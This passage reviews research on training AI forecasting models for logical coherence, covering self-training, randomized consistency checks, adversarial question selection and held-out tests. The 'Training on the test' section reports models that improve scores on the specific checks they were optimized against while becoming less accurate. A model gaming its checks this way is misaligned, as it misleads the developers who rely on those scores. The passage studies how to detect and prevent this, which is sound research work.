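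In each of 300 rounds of self-training, the model received prompts made from statements it strongly believed, continued the text, and then trained on its most confident continuations mixed with some of the original text. No one labeled the statements as true or false. The training was meant to make the model write out the consequences of its firmest beliefs and adjust its other beliefs to fit them. Violations of the product-rule condition and of the rule about the order of evidence fell substantially. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, an earlier study with a similar artificial language, found that beliefs became more informative as they became more coherent, so the models weren't simply moving their probabilities toward 50%.

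Self-training also helped when Betz and Richardson taught the models a new fact that contradicted an existing belief. With self-training, the models learned the fact and stayed about as coherent as before. When trained on the new fact alone, they became much less coherent. A forecasting model trained on each day's news might also lose coherence, but the experiment used an artificial language with 200 items and two relations, which is far simpler than the news. Betz and Richardson warn that their results may not hold for natural languages or larger models.

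### Training on the test

Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs and ArbitrageForecaster's Negation version show that optimizing for a few checks can improve scores on those checks while making the answers less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few checks at random for each training question. A model that can't predict which checks will be used has to satisfy many at once. Applying one randomly chosen check also takes only about six model calls on average, instead of 49 for all ten. But if the checks always come from the same ten, a model can still learn to pass only those.

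Andrews, like Paleka and colleagues, therefore suggests having an adversarial second model choose the questions. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version in which a small network divided its stake among four bets that could exploit the model and four decoys based on false logical relations, without labels to distinguish them. The network learned to put 75% of its stake on the real bets, up from about 50%. Training the model against this network made it about as coherent as training it against the best possible bets.

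That adversary only chose from a prepared list. One that wrote its own questions could find new weaknesses, but it could also succeed by writing logically flawed questions. Training on faulty complements, for example, would teach a coherent model to give wrong answers, so someone would have to check the questions' logic.

Developers can also keep part of the test out of training. CORE trained only on options joined by "or". Its violation was 6.6 to 7.0 points with wordings such as "one of" and "any of", close to the 5.8 points with "or". With a slash between the options, it was 11.7 points, down from 17.9 before training. Dragonevskiy ran a similar test on a different model, using a new Russian phrase for negation. The median profit was 0.005, compared with almost zero for the phrase used in training and 0.126 for the control.

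Both tests changed the wording but kept the same logical relation. ArbitrageForecaster's results suggest that a stricter test is needed, since correcting forecasts for one relation made them less consistent with others. Developers could leave whole kinds of check, such as the product rule, out of training and then test the model on them, while also measuring its accuracy on resolved questions.
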